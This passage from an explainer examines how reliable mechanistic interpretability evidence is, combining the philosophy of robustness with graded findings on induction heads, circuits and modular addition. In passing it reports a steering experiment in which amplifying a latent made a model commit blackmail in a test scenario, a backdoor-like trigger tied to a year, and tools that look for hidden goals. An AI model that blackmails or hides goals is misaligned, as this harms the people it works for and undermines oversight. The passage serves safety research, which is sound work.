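An unusual activation does not by itself make an experiment misleading. In the network with three neurons, copying the third neuron gives the values 1, 0 and 5. No input would produce these values, but the patch correctly identifies the route the signal takes. An effect that appears only at strengths far beyond those ordinary text produces is more suspicious, so researchers should record the normal range and try several strengths.

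### Heads that passed three checks and failed a fourth

Researchers often assign an attention head a role, such as selecting addition, after it passes three checks: ablating the head impairs the model's performance, a probe can read the task from the head's activation, and restoring that activation repairs the damage. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) asked whether such heads can also transfer a computation to another prompt.

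In the clearest case, the model Qwen2.5-7B added and subtracted clock times. Ablating five selected heads made the right answer about 6.5 times less likely on average, but at most 1.6 times less likely on other kinds of task. Restoring the leading head's original activations on the prompt repaired 82% of the damage.

Quirke then copied this head's activations from a prompt that asked for addition into one that asked for subtraction. The first prompt's answer became about 3.4 times more likely, which on its own would suggest that the head carries the instruction to add. When the first prompt also asked for subtraction, though, its answer became about 3.8 times more likely. The head evidently carries something about the prompt, but the experiment gives no reason to think that it carries the instruction to add.

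None of the heads that Quirke put through the transfer test passed it. The full test covered about 8 of the 15 combinations of three models and five kinds of task. A test that nothing passes may be too insensitive, so Quirke also tried it on a "function vector", an average activation that is known to carry a task. Adding the vector to prompts that left the task open raised Qwen's success rate from 27% to 80%. Adding the vector had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task, which is closer to what the heads had to overcome. Quirke also trained three tiny transformers to add and subtract. In one of them, a similar intervention overrode the instruction 94% of the time, compared with 33% for the best random control. The other two had not formed a compact signal to move.

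The failures are therefore weak evidence that no head carries such an instruction, but much better evidence that the usual three checks do not establish that one does. A head could also have a real function that does not transfer, such as tracking the context of its own prompt.

### Predicting which latents will steer

A latent's label is a poor guide to what intervening on it will do. In May 2026, Goel, Kauvar and Turner described two transcoder latents in *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, a note that Anthropic asks readers to treat as preliminary. Both latents were active on the prompt "What is the color of grass?", responded to mentions of green, and promoted words for green. Suppressing one changed the model's answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

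The two latents fed into different later latents. The one that had no effect was connected to latents for the numerical codes that programmers use for colours. When the researchers asked for the code for green and suppressed this latent, the model gave the code for blue.

They then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking latents, with one in each group that would change the answer to a particular prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates from most to least likely. The score was

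$$\frac{\text{rank of the right latent} - 1}{\text{number of candidates} - 1}$$

so 0 is perfect and guessing would average 0.5. Opus scored 0.446 when it saw the texts on which each latent was most active and the words it promoted. It scored 0.355 when it also saw the later latents that each one fed. This is a modest improvement on a small sample. The more striking number is the 0.446, which means that the usual descriptions were barely better than guessing for latents that look alike.

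The researchers also compared several latents related to desperation. Adding one of them made Claude Haiku 4.5 commit blackmail in a test scenario where it would normally refuse, and adding the others did not. The connections of this latent suggested acting on desperation, whereas the others seemed to concern discussing it. The experiment shows that amplifying the latent can produce blackmail, but not that the model would ever amplify it by itself.

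### Forty-five thousand explanations of one small network

An explanation that passes every test may have rivals that also pass. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such rivals in networks small enough to search thoroughly. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

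One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, then answer 1 if either check succeeds. These algorithms have different intermediate steps, so it seems reasonable to ask which one the network uses.

Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own, and found 85. They then interpreted each circuit as a set of logical steps and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 explanations in total. Next, they started with two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that could implement them. They required that swapping corresponding values between runs always have the same effect on the network as on the algorithm. Both algorithms passed this test, in a total of 159 different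 arrangements.

One neuron can have two interpretations. Suppose its activation is 0, 1 or 2, depending on how many of its two inputs are 1. A researcher who draws the line between 0 and 1 will say that the neuron detects "at least one", and one who draws it between 1 and 2 will say that it detects "both". The number of possible interpretations of the network multiplies with each neuron that allows such a choice.

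Larger networks had more explanations. As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had only one explanation. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but not to one, and choosing the simplest circuit did not yield a unique explanation either.

These counts overstate the disagreement somewhat. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, and some of the 85 circuits may differ only by a neuron that hardly matters. The networks are also tiny and structured very differently from a language model. But two different algorithms passed the same strict test in the same network, and nobody has shown that this stops happening in larger ones.

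### Too little evidence and several sufficient causes

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates two reasons why a behaviour can have several explanations. Sometimes the evidence does not distinguish between them (underspecification), and sometimes the model has several mechanisms that are each sufficient for the behaviour (overdetermination).

If two activations both rise whenever a text mentions something blue, probes alone cannot show which one the model uses. If the model uses only one, ablating each in turn would show which.

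Now suppose the model uses both activations, a and b, and answers "blue" if either is high. Ablating a changes nothing, and neither does ablating b. One team could show that a is sufficient and another could show the same for b, and each might announce that it had found the mechanism. The mistake is to look for a single mechanism. Ablating both together reveals that there are two. (The backup head was different, because it was inactive until something went wrong.)

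The paper recommends addressing underspecification by restricting the kinds of explanation researchers consider, for example to simple ones. This can produce a unique answer, but the restriction is then an assumption, and researchers should report it as one. For overdetermination, the paper recommends more targeted interventions. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, only one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. Dropping a test never helps, because it can only increase the number of explanations that pass.

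### Realists and pragmatists

Realists, such as Ayonrinde and Jaburi, believe that a network has its own explanation and want criteria strict enough to single it out. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of a network's internal states and to justify leaving out any component. They also suggest combining several different kinds of criteria.

Pragmatists accept any explanation that predicts and controls the model well enough for a stated purpose. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, for example, describe the world differently but make the same predictions, so an engineer can use either. Méloux and colleagues see the dispute over patching in these terms. Makelov and colleagues wanted to know which route GPT-2 normally uses, while Wu and colleagues argued in part that a direction which predicts and controls the output is useful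 whether or not GPT-2 normally uses it.

Realists should give pragmatists some evidence that one explanation fits the model better than its rivals. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues, without rejecting realism, that anyone who wants to recover the true algorithm needs evidence that only one algorithm fits. Until they have it, they should report all the remaining explanations, or at least say that others exist. They should also be able to say what difference choosing one explanation over another would make. If two explanations agree about every possible input and every possible intervention, it is hard to see what a safety engineer would gain by choosing between them.

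Pragmatists have to say in advance what an explanation is for, which prompts and interventions it covers, and how much error they will accept. Once they have, which explanation does best is no longer a matter of taste. They still need null models and estimates of uncertainty, since a tool that looks useful can work just as well on a random network. They also have to tell realists where the explanation stops working. Two explanations of refusal might predict the same behavior on every prompt in a test set but different behavior on a jailbreak that appears later, and a developer who has checked only the test set has no grounds for relying on either explanation for that jailbreak.

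## Judging whether two methods are independent

Interventions, probes and SAEs can all mislead, so researchers often look for a second method that gives the same result. Agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence if both could have made the same mistake.

### Dense bodies and the argument from coincidence

Hacking describes a good example in *Microscopes*. Under a low-powered electron microscope, blood platelets contain small dots that biologists call dense bodies, which means only that they show up in this kind of microscope without any stain. The dots move and change as cells develop or become diseased, so biologists guessed that they had some function. But they could have been artefacts of the microscope.

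Hacking's mentor, Richard Skaer, expected to prove that the dots were artifacts of the electron microscope. The test used slices of platelet on a tiny metal grid with a letter in each square. An electron microscope and a fluorescence microscope, which records light that a dye gives off, each produced a set of pictures, and the letters made it possible to find the same piece of the same cell in both. The dots were in exactly the same places, and within five minutes of looking at the finished pictures Skaer knew he had been wrong.

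Hacking thinks it would be a "preposterous coincidence" if two physical processes with almost nothing in common kept producing the same pattern of dots and the dots were not in the cell. This argument from coincidence does not depend on a theory of what dense bodies are or do, which Hacking leaves to biochemists.

He makes the same argument about the grid. Its makers draw a large lettered grid in pen and ink, shrink it photographically and deposit metal on the result. A dozen kinds of microscope then show the letters they drew. The grid is like a behaviour planted in a language model, because people know what the instruments should show.

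Nederbragt (2003), in *Strategies to improve the reliability of a theory*, points out that both sets of platelet pictures came from the same samples, so dots that formed during collection, storage or preparation of the blood would have appeared in both. The agreement between them rules out an artefact of either microscope, but not an artefact of the preparation.

The philosopher William Wimsatt gave the general idea its usual name, robustness, in 1981. A result is robust if people can detect, produce or derive it in several independent ways. Houkes, Seselja and Vaesen explain that he applied this to observations and to theoretical models, where one checks which results survive a change of assumptions. He called agreement among methods that only seem independent "pseudorobustness".

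### The mesosome

In the 1950s, better ways of preserving and slicing bacteria let electron microscopists see inside them in detail, and the microscopists found bag-shaped pockets of membrane. Nanninga (2023), in *Molecular Cytology of 'Little Animals'*, recalls that Chapman and Hillier called these pockets peripheral bodies in 1953 and that Fitz-James named them mesosomes in 1960. Woutera van Iterson, who ran the Amsterdam laboratory where Nanninga worked, preferred "chondrioids" because she supposed they were the bacterial equivalent of mitochondria, the parts of animal and plant cells that release energy.

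The evidence for mesosomes looked varied. *Robustness and Independent Evidence* (Stegenga and Menon, 2017) reports that Fitz-James preserved bacteria in several ways, saw mesosomes through both electron and light microscopes, and claimed to see them in living bacteria with a special stain. Biochemists also purified mesosomes from several species and tried to work out their function.

Mesosomes also suited a popular theory. In 1963 François Jacob and colleagues proposed that a bacterium's DNA is attached to its membrane, and that the growing membrane pulls the two copies of the DNA apart before the cell divides. Antoinette Ryter's slices of *Bacillus subtilis* showed mesosomes touching the DNA, which led to a model where the mesosome splits in two and each half takes one copy. In *The Bacterial Nucleoid*, a colleague of Nanninga's remembers looking with van Iterson at pictures of another bacterium.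 Van Iterson saw threads of DNA running towards the membrane and took them as confirmation of Jacob's proposal.

Fitz-James's methods shared the step of chemically preparing the bacteria. Around 1967 Nanninga began using freeze-fracturing, which requires no chemical fixative. The microscopist freezes living cells, cracks them open in a vacuum, coats the broken surface with metal and examines the metal copy. Nanninga eventually concluded that mesosomes did not appear in cells prepared this way. When he treated the bacteria with osmium tetroxide, a common fixative, before freezing and cracking them, mesosomes appeared.

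This was much better than adding another method that disagreed. Freeze-fracturing did show mesosomes after the fixative, so it was able to show them. Freezing might still destroy mesosomes that a fixative hasn't hardened first, but yeast cells frozen for this technique can keep growing after they thaw, which suggests that freezing does little damage.

People at conferences reacted to these results with disbelief and sometimes hostility. Nanninga ended a 1971 paper by advising "some care" in drawing conclusions from chemically fixed material, and now says this wording was milder than his real opinion. Hudson (2003), in *Mesosomes and Scientific Methodology*, dates the retraction to the late 1970s and early 1980s.

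Mesosomes can still be informative even though they are artefacts. *Diaphorin, a Polyketide Produced by a Bacterial Symbiont of the Asian Citrus Psyllid* (2022) reports that structures resembling mesosomes were common in *B. subtilis* grown with a toxin but inconspicuous in untreated bacteria. The fixative apparently produces them more readily when the membrane is already damaged.

### Rasmussen, Culp and Hudson

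The historian Nicolas Rasmussen concluded in 1993 that robustness had failed a fair test. For 15 years microscopists had found mesosomes with a variety of preparation techniques, and the mesosomes turned out to be artefacts. He also denied that robustness had eventually settled the question. He thought the episode resembled the dispute over Weber's gravitational waves, because microscopists judged experiments by whether they gave the expected result.

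Culp (1994), in *Defending Robustness*, replied that a fuller reading of the research shows the opposite, because the data against mesosomes were more robust. As Nederbragt summarises her argument, the techniques that supported mesosomes nearly all relied on chemical fixation, so they were less independent than one would expect from their number. The evidence against mesosomes kept growing and included freeze-fracturing, as well as biochemical studies that had failed to find any special function for them.

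Hudson (1999), in *Mesosomes*, doubted that robustness mattered at all. He thinks microbiologists used what he calls "reliable process reasoning", in which they asked which process they had most reason to trust and decided that it was freeze-fracturing. In a 2013 book he went further and argued that scientists who have used the most reliable method available can ignore the rest. *Seeing Things*, a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, objects with a medical example. Suppose one small randomised trial finds that a drug reduces the risk of death by 2%, and ten large studies of a less trusted kind find that it increases the risk by 1%. A doctor would be wrong to ignore the ten studies.

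Culp has a good answer to Rasmussen, because agreement among methods that share a chemical step was never strong evidence. But that answer was easier to give in 1994 than in 1965, when nobody had much reason to suspect that step. Hudson is right that microbiologists had to decide which process to trust. Nederbragt asks why they would have re-examined chemical fixation if no other method had disagreed with it. In Nanninga's experiments, a different method raised the doubt, and a direct comparison then showed which process was at fault.

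### Independent errors

Two methods can use different materials and rely on different theories, as electron and fluorescence microscopes do. Stegenga and Menon call this ontic independence and argue that it is not enough. Two results E₁ and E₂ that each support a claim H should also satisfy

$$P(E_1, E_2 \mid H) = P(E_1 \mid H)\,P(E_2 \mid H)$$

$$P(E_1, E_2 \mid \text{not-}H) = P(E_1 \mid \text{not-}H)\,P(E_2 \mid \text{not-}H)$$

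Two methods are conditionally independent if, once we know whether a claim is true, one method's result does not help us predict the other's. Until we know, the results will normally be related. Two thermometers in the same patient should agree because both respond to the patient's temperature, but once we know the temperature, an error in one should not help us predict an error in the other.

If a claim is false, two methods that share an artefact are not independent tests of it. For example, bacteria have no mesosomes, but someone who has seen what look like mesosomes after using one chemical fixative should expect to see them after using a similar one.

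Pseudorobust evidence can also support a true claim. In 1944 Oswald Avery and colleagues argued that genes are made of DNA. They had extracted a substance that could pass a trait from one strain of bacteria to another, and six kinds of evidence, including its chemical composition, its molecular weight and the enzymes that inactivated it, indicated that it was DNA. Critics replied that all six used the same purified sample, which might have contained up to 5% undetected protein, and that the protein might have transferred the trait. The claim about DNA turned out to be true, but the critics were right that six tests of one possibly contaminated sample are much weaker evidence than six independent tests.

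Stegenga and Menon also give an example in which ontic independence holds and the argument still fails. Half the suspects in a murder come from La Jolla, and the murderer left a blond hair and some type A blood. Among the La Jolla suspects, 60% are blond and 60% have type A blood, compared with 40% of the others in each case. Either clue alone raises the probability that the murderer is from La Jolla from 50% to 60%. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both characteristics, compared with 40% of the others, so the two clues together lower it to 33%. The hair and blood tests share no important assumption, and the argument fails because of how the two characteristics are distributed among the suspects. Stegenga and Menon admit that the case is contrived and do not suggest that such cases are common.

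In *Evidential Diversity and the Triangulation of Phenomena*, Kuorikoski and Marchionni (2016) make the requirement easier to apply by saying that the methods should not share systematic errors. Independence in this sense is a matter of degree and depends on the claim being tested. Two kinds of brain scan, fMRI and MEG, give fairly independent evidence that a brain region is active, because fMRI tracks oxygen in the blood and MEG tracks the currents that nerve cells produce. They are much less independent as evidence of what the region does, because both rely on the same hypotheses about which mental functions belong to which regions. Similarly, two interpretability tools might give independent evidence that a direction affects the output, but not that its label is correct.

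Methods may safely share an assumption that nobody has good reason to doubt. Several kinds of microscope rely on wave optics, and Stegenga and Menon see no problem with that, because wave optics is well established.

The second method should therefore suit the error one is worried about. Nederbragt worked with biologists who wanted to know whether bacteria had entered cow udder cells. They killed the bacteria outside the cells with an antibiotic, broke the cells open and counted the survivors. But a few bacteria could have survived on the surface if the cells made an enzyme that broke down the antibiotic nearby. Repeating the experiment with another antibiotic would have helped little. An electron microscope would have been more useful because it would have let them look for bacteria inside the cells.

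In *Convergence Arguments in the Philosophy of Science*, Hudson (2026) objects that conditional independence is too easy to satisfy. If a claim is true, a reliable instrument is as likely to detect it on the second run as on the first. Scientists could then keep raising the probability of the claim by repeating one experiment with trivial changes, which he considers absurd.

Kuorikoski and Marchionni had already answered an earlier version of this objection. Repeated runs of a method are independent only if the method has no systematic error. In that case repetition is appropriate, as when a statistician takes more random samples to estimate an average. If the method is biased, every run shares the bias, and the runs fail the condition for false claims. Hudson concentrates on the case where the claim is true.

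In one of Hudson's examples, ten witnesses report the same six characters on a car's number plate, but the driver has a device that displays a false number. The witnesses stood in different places and all read the plate correctly, and an eleventh would only report the same false number. Ten interpretability tools could fail in the same way if they were all applied to the same misleading set of prompts.

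### The arithmetic of agreement

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a certain hidden goal. Two tools test for it, and each gives a positive result with probability 0.9 if the goal is there and 0.3 if it is not. By Bayes' rule, a positive from one tool multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.3, or 3. The odds rise from 0.25 to 0.75, which is a probability of 0.43. If the tools' errors are independent, a positive from the second tool multiplies the odds by 3 again.

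| Result | Probability if the goal is there | Probability if it is not | Ratio | New probability of the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One positive | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.43 |
| Two positives, independent errors | 0.81 | 0.09 | 9 | 0.69 |
| Two positives, tools that always agree | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.43 |
| Two positives, a shared artefact | 0.81 | 0.2125 | 3.8 | 0.49 |

Suppose the shared artefact is something in the prompts that triggers both tools in 20% of the cases where there is no goal. Each tool's false-positive rate stays at 0.3 if it also errs independently in 12.5% of the remaining cases, since 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3. The probability that both tools give a false positive in the same case is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125², or 0.2125.

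The artefact doesn't change either tool's error rates when that tool is tested alone, but it reduces what a second positive adds from 26 percentage points to 6.

Adding more tools with the same weakness can lower the probability that the goal is real. Three positives give a probability of 0.47, slightly lower than with two, and ten give 0.30. At least one of ten such tools would miss a real goal about 65% of the time, whereas the artefact triggers all ten whenever it occurs, so complete agreement starts to suggest the artefact. Philosophers have found other exceptions to the principle that more varied evidence gives more support, and *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* concludes that the principle is at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb".

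Stegenga and Menon warn that scientists often cannot tell whether the conditions for independence hold. Interpretability researchers can sometimes test whether two tools err independently. They could run both tools on 100 models known to lack the goal. If each tool raises a false alarm on 30 models and the errors are independent, both should raise false alarms on about 9 of the same models. If they overlap on about 21, they share a source of error. The same test on models with planted goals would show whether the tools tend to miss the same ones. Kuorikoski and Marchionni say that brain researchers came to trust fMRI in a similar way, after experimenters stimulated a macaque's brain directly and found that the scans responded reliably. The measured rates will apply to another model only if the test models resemble it.

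### What pairs of interpretability tools share

In the comparison below, attribution means estimating each component's effect from how steeply the output changes with that component's value, which is faster than patching the components one by one. Each entry describes a typical study in which one team uses both tools. The entries are ordered from the pair whose agreement is the strongest evidence to the pair whose agreement is the weakest.

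| Pair | Linearity | Prompts | Labelling model | Code library | Research team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal tool and behaviour | Not shared | Shared unless somebody writes new ones | Shared if one model labels latents and grades answers | Mostly separate | Shared |
| SAE and neurons | Partly shared: only the SAE learns new directions | Usually shared | Usually shared | Usually shared | Shared |
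| SAE and probe | Shared | Partly shared: the probe also needs labelled sentences | Shared if one model labels both the latents and the sentences | Usually shared | Shared |
| Patching and attribution | Only attribution assumes it | Shared | Neither needs one | Usually shared | Shared |

Agreement between an internal tool and a model's behaviour is the strongest evidence when the tool predicts behaviour that nobody has seen. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, discuss CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Some of its neurons respond both to images and to written words. Someone who knew this could predict that CLIP would mistake an apple for a phone if the apple had a paper label reading "phone", and it does. A flaw in how the researchers interpreted the neurons could hardly have caused CLIP's mistake.

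Agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence if researchers already knew about the behaviour and searched inside the model until they found something to match it. The agreement is also stronger evidence of what a model will do than of how the model does it.

The sparsity penalty used to train an SAE can create latents, but the model's neurons existed before that training. A neuron that matches a latent is therefore some evidence that the latent is not just a product of that training. The match does not protect against bad prompts. If every tree in the texts stands beside a sidewalk, a neuron for trees will look like a neuron for street trees, just as the merged latent did. The match also does not protect against a generous labeller, who could easily write "blue" for both a latent and a neuron.

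A sparse autoencoder (SAE) and a probe both look for directions in activations, usually from the same layer. If most of the sentences about blue things describe the outdoors, both may find a direction for the outdoors rather than for blue. Their agreement protects against some mistakes in the probe's labels, because SAE training doesn't use those labels. But neither tool tests whether the model uses the direction, so a positive result from the second tool adds almost no evidence that it does.

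**Patching and attribution.** Attribution of this kind is largely a quick estimate of what patching would show. When the two agree, researchers learn that the estimate was accurate, but badly chosen prompts or a bad measure of success would make both results wrong. Hudson's advice to rely on the more reliable method works well here. This pair is last because the second result adds so little, but patching alone is still better evidence that a model uses something than an SAE and a probe together.

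This ranking is a judgement based on how the tools work, and measured rates of joint error could overturn it. A team can also make any of the pairs more independent by changing what the tools share. It could write new prompts for the second tool, use a different model for the labelling, or have somebody else write the second tool's code, since a bug in shared code, such as reading activations from the wrong layer, would affect both tools. Using more tools without changing what they share adds little. *Evidential Variety and Mixed-Methods Research in Social Science* (Kuorikoski and Marchionni, 2023) argues that variety of evidence matters, not variety of data or methods.

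### When two tools disagree

Suppose one tool for detecting a hidden goal gives a positive result and the other a negative one. If their errors are independent, the likelihood ratio is (0.9 × 0.1)/(0.3 × 0.7), or about 0.43, and the probability of the goal falls from 20% to 10%, because a real goal would usually have triggered both tools. With the shared artefact, the probability stays at about 20%. The artefact would also have triggered both tools, so a split result rules it out, which roughly cancels the evidence against the goal.

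These calculations require error rates. Kuorikoski and Marchionni advise people who have no way of weighing the methods against each other to suspend judgement, because all they have learned is that something is wrong. With interpretability tools, one can often say what is likely to be wrong:

- If a probe finds blue but an SAE has no latent for it, the information is probably there. The SAE may be too small, or may have divided blue among several more specific latents.
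- If an SAE has a latent for blue but no neuron matches it, the model may spread the concept over many neurons, or the SAE may have created the latent. Ablating the latent's direction would help to decide, but only if the researcher also ablates random directions for comparison.
- If patching and attribution disagree, the effect is probably not proportional to the size of the change, and the patching result is the better guide to what that change does.
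- If the model shows a behaviour that an internal tool did not detect, the tool missed it.

The hardest case for safety is when an internal tool indicates a dangerous behaviour that the model never shows in testing. This could be a false alarm, or nobody may have tried the right trigger, as happened with the model that brought up Israeli food only when the year was 2027. Researchers should not dismiss the internal evidence because the model passed a behavioural test, unless that test would probably have triggered the behaviour if it existed.

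Nanninga took the step he suspected, treatment with osmium tetroxide, from the method that showed mesosomes and added it to the method that did not. Researchers whose tools give different results can likewise swap one part of their methods at a time. For example, they could run the SAE on the probe's sentences, or use the model that labelled the latents to label the neurons. If the results agree after a swap, the swapped part is the first thing to investigate.

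## Which interpretability findings hold up across methods

Only a few interpretability findings have had enough follow-up work to be graded. Five checks matter most: whether the result beats a null model, whether it survives new seeds and settings, whether an intervention has the predicted effect, whether methods with different assumptions agree, and whether another team finds the same thing. Here, a claim is strong if it passes all five, at least for the most part, and moderate if it passes most of them. A provisional claim rests mainly on one team's work, and a weak one fails a check it needed to pass. One finding can have several grades, depending on how much people claim for it.

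### Induction heads

Suppose a story introduces Marlow Finch and later mentions "Marlow". At the second "Marlow", an induction head attends to the word that followed the first one and makes "Finch" more likely to come next. Catherine Olsson and colleagues defined these heads by this copying behaviour in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). They also argued that induction heads play a major role in in-context learning, a model's ability to learn from its prompt without any change to its weights.

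The narrow claim that induction heads copy earlier tokens has held up very well. Researchers usually test it on random tokens repeated twice, because knowing English does not help to predict them. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) examined eight small open models. The top head in each scored between 0.87 and 0.98 for attending to the right token, compared with about 0.01 for a random head. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers ablated all the induction heads in three models that could learn artificial sequences from the prompt. The two smaller models fell to chance, and the third did much worse than before. Ablating the same number of other heads did little harm.

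*Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) provides evidence from changing how models are built, rather than from damaging finished ones. The researchers gave some models a separate module for copying. On sequences of 128 tokens, these models had 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models, and they copied better. This suggests that induction heads mainly do copying, since there would otherwise be no obvious reason for most of them to disappear.

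However, induction heads do not do the copying alone. In one model, Pythia-70m, ablating the MLP in the same layer hurt copying more than ablating the top induction head did. The number of induction heads also depends on how they are defined. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) counted a head only if it both attended to the right token and made that token more likely, and only 7 of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B met both criteria.

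The broad claim about in-context learning now has less support. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Most researchers now use the term for few-shot learning, in which the prompt gives several examples of a task, such as countries with their capitals, and then a new case. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, used both measures on 12 models to compare induction heads with function-vector heads, whose average activation can transfer a task from one prompt to another.

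Induction heads and function-vector heads are mostly distinct, but a head that scores high as one tends to score fairly high as the other, so ablating the top induction heads can remove some function-vector heads too. When Yin and Steinhardt spared the top function-vector heads, ablating induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as ablating random heads, at least in models with more than a billion parameters. Ablating function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still seriously reduced accuracy. On the older measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in most of the models.

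*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in three more models. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) mixed repeated snippets into the training text to strengthen induction heads. This reliably increased induction-head activity but did not reliably improve few-shot performance.

As of 2026, there is strong evidence that many language models contain induction heads, which copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. The evidence does not support the claim that these heads drive few-shot learning in larger models. They may help it develop, since Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads were induction heads earlier in training.

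### The circuit for Mary and John

Kevin Wang and colleagues describe a circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small for the sentences about Mary and John. Some of them, called name movers, copy a name from earlier in the sentence. Others respond to the repeated name and make the name movers less likely to copy it.

Researchers have mostly judged such circuits by how well they do the task. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) looked separately at the prompts GPT-2 gets wrong. When they set the heads outside the circuit to their average values, the circuit chose the same name as GPT-2 on 99.5% of the prompts GPT-2 answered correctly, but on only 15.2% of its errors. Because there were only two names to choose from, the circuit gave the right answer on the remaining errors, which made it better at the task than the model it was supposed to explain.

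An overall agreement score hides a circuit's failure to reproduce the model's errors, because those errors are rare. GPT-2 got 225 of the 26,000 prompts in one test set wrong, so a fake circuit that always gave the right name would agree with it on 99.1% of that set. Circuits found by three automated methods also missed most of the errors.

When GPT-2 makes an error, it may often prefer the wrong answer only slightly, so a small inaccuracy in the circuit could reverse the result. This explained part of the gap on some other tasks, but on this one a gap remained when Zhang and colleagues compared errors with equally close correct answers. They then added 63 combinations of a head and a position in the sentence to the circuit. On new prompts, the share of errors it reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while the share of correct answers it reproduced fell by 0.4 percentage points. Random extensions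 of the same size did worse.

In the traced errors, the added parts worked by changing what the original heads attended to. This is good evidence that the 26 original heads matter but are not the whole mechanism.

The finding is also specific to one model. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a Mamba model, which is not a transformer, solves the same task differently. It shifts each name forward by one position and performs the key operations in its 39th layer. Even within GPT-2 small, Mahale's many analyses differed on which layers held most of the circuit. The claim that holds up, with a moderate grade, is that GPT-2 small completes these sentences correctly mainly through heads that copy names and heads that discourage copying the repeated name.

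### Addition on a clock face

Networks that learn modular addition place each number on a circle, like the hours on a 12-hour clock, where 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. They use several circles at once, and each circle has its own frequency, which is the speed at which the numbers go round it.

Neel Nanda and colleagues concluded in 2023 that their transformer adds the angles. Here 270 + 150 makes 420, which is the same position as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues named this the clock algorithm and reported that some networks use a different one, the pizza. A pizza network adds the two points as if they were arrows from the centre of the circle:

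$$(\cos\theta_a + \cos\theta_b,\ \sin\theta_a + \sin\theta_b) = 2\cos\tfrac{\theta_a-\theta_b}{2}\left(\cos\tfrac{\theta_a+\theta_b}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{\theta_a+\theta_b}{2}\right)$$

For 9 and 5, the combined arrow points halfway between them, at 210 degrees, and the rest of the network has to double this angle to reach 420 degrees. The arrow's length depends on how far apart the numbers are. For 9 and 3, which are opposite each other, the arrows cancel, so this circle gives no information and the network has to rely on the other frequencies.

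In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In the first MLP layer of both, they found the same flat disc, which is the shape that adding arrows produces. They then trained hundreds of networks, and the two designs gave almost identical results. Networks that receive the two numbers side by side form a doughnut-shaped surface, and the disc is a flattened version of it. They concluded that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice. This matters because a finding about one network would be a poor guide to the next if networks could learn unrelated algorithms for such a simple task.

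*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) fits the rival accounts into one scheme. Each frequency narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the right answer is the candidate that best fits all the sets. Although the scheme is general, it makes a testable prediction that the number of frequencies a network needs will grow only with the logarithm of the clock's size (the modulus). The team tested this on clocks of many sizes and found that it held.

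These two papers share most of their authors, so they count as one team's conclusion about which algorithm is correct. The underlying observation about waves has much wider support. Nanda and colleagues had backed it with ablations. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), He, Wang and colleagues at Yale trained a simpler network, and each of its 512 neurons responded to a single frequency. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports periodic features in a model that generates images. The waves need not be smooth, as *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports input weights that look more like square waves.

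Researchers could easily have missed the waves, as a related task shows. Earlier studies of modular multiplication had found that networks used every frequency, with no simple pattern. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, traced this to the order in which researchers had listed the numbers. If the numbers are written as powers of a single number and listed by exponent, multiplication becomes addition. On a 7-hour clock, for example, the powers of 3 from 3¹ to 3⁶ are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. Multiplying 2 (3²) by 6 (3³) means adding the exponents to get 3⁵, which is 5.

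Nguyen reordered the inputs when analysing a network that multiplied modulo 113. In the usual order, none of its 512 neurons responded mainly to one frequency, but in the new order 496 of them did. The activations were the same both times, so the "dense" pattern seen in the usual order was an artefact of the analysis. Someone had to guess the right mathematics before the simpler pattern appeared.

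There is strong evidence that small networks trained on modular addition represent numbers as waves of particular frequencies. The evidence that they all use nearly the same algorithm is moderate, because that claim still needs to be tested by people who did not propose it.

### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model answered "Austin". It might have identified the state and then recalled its capital, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

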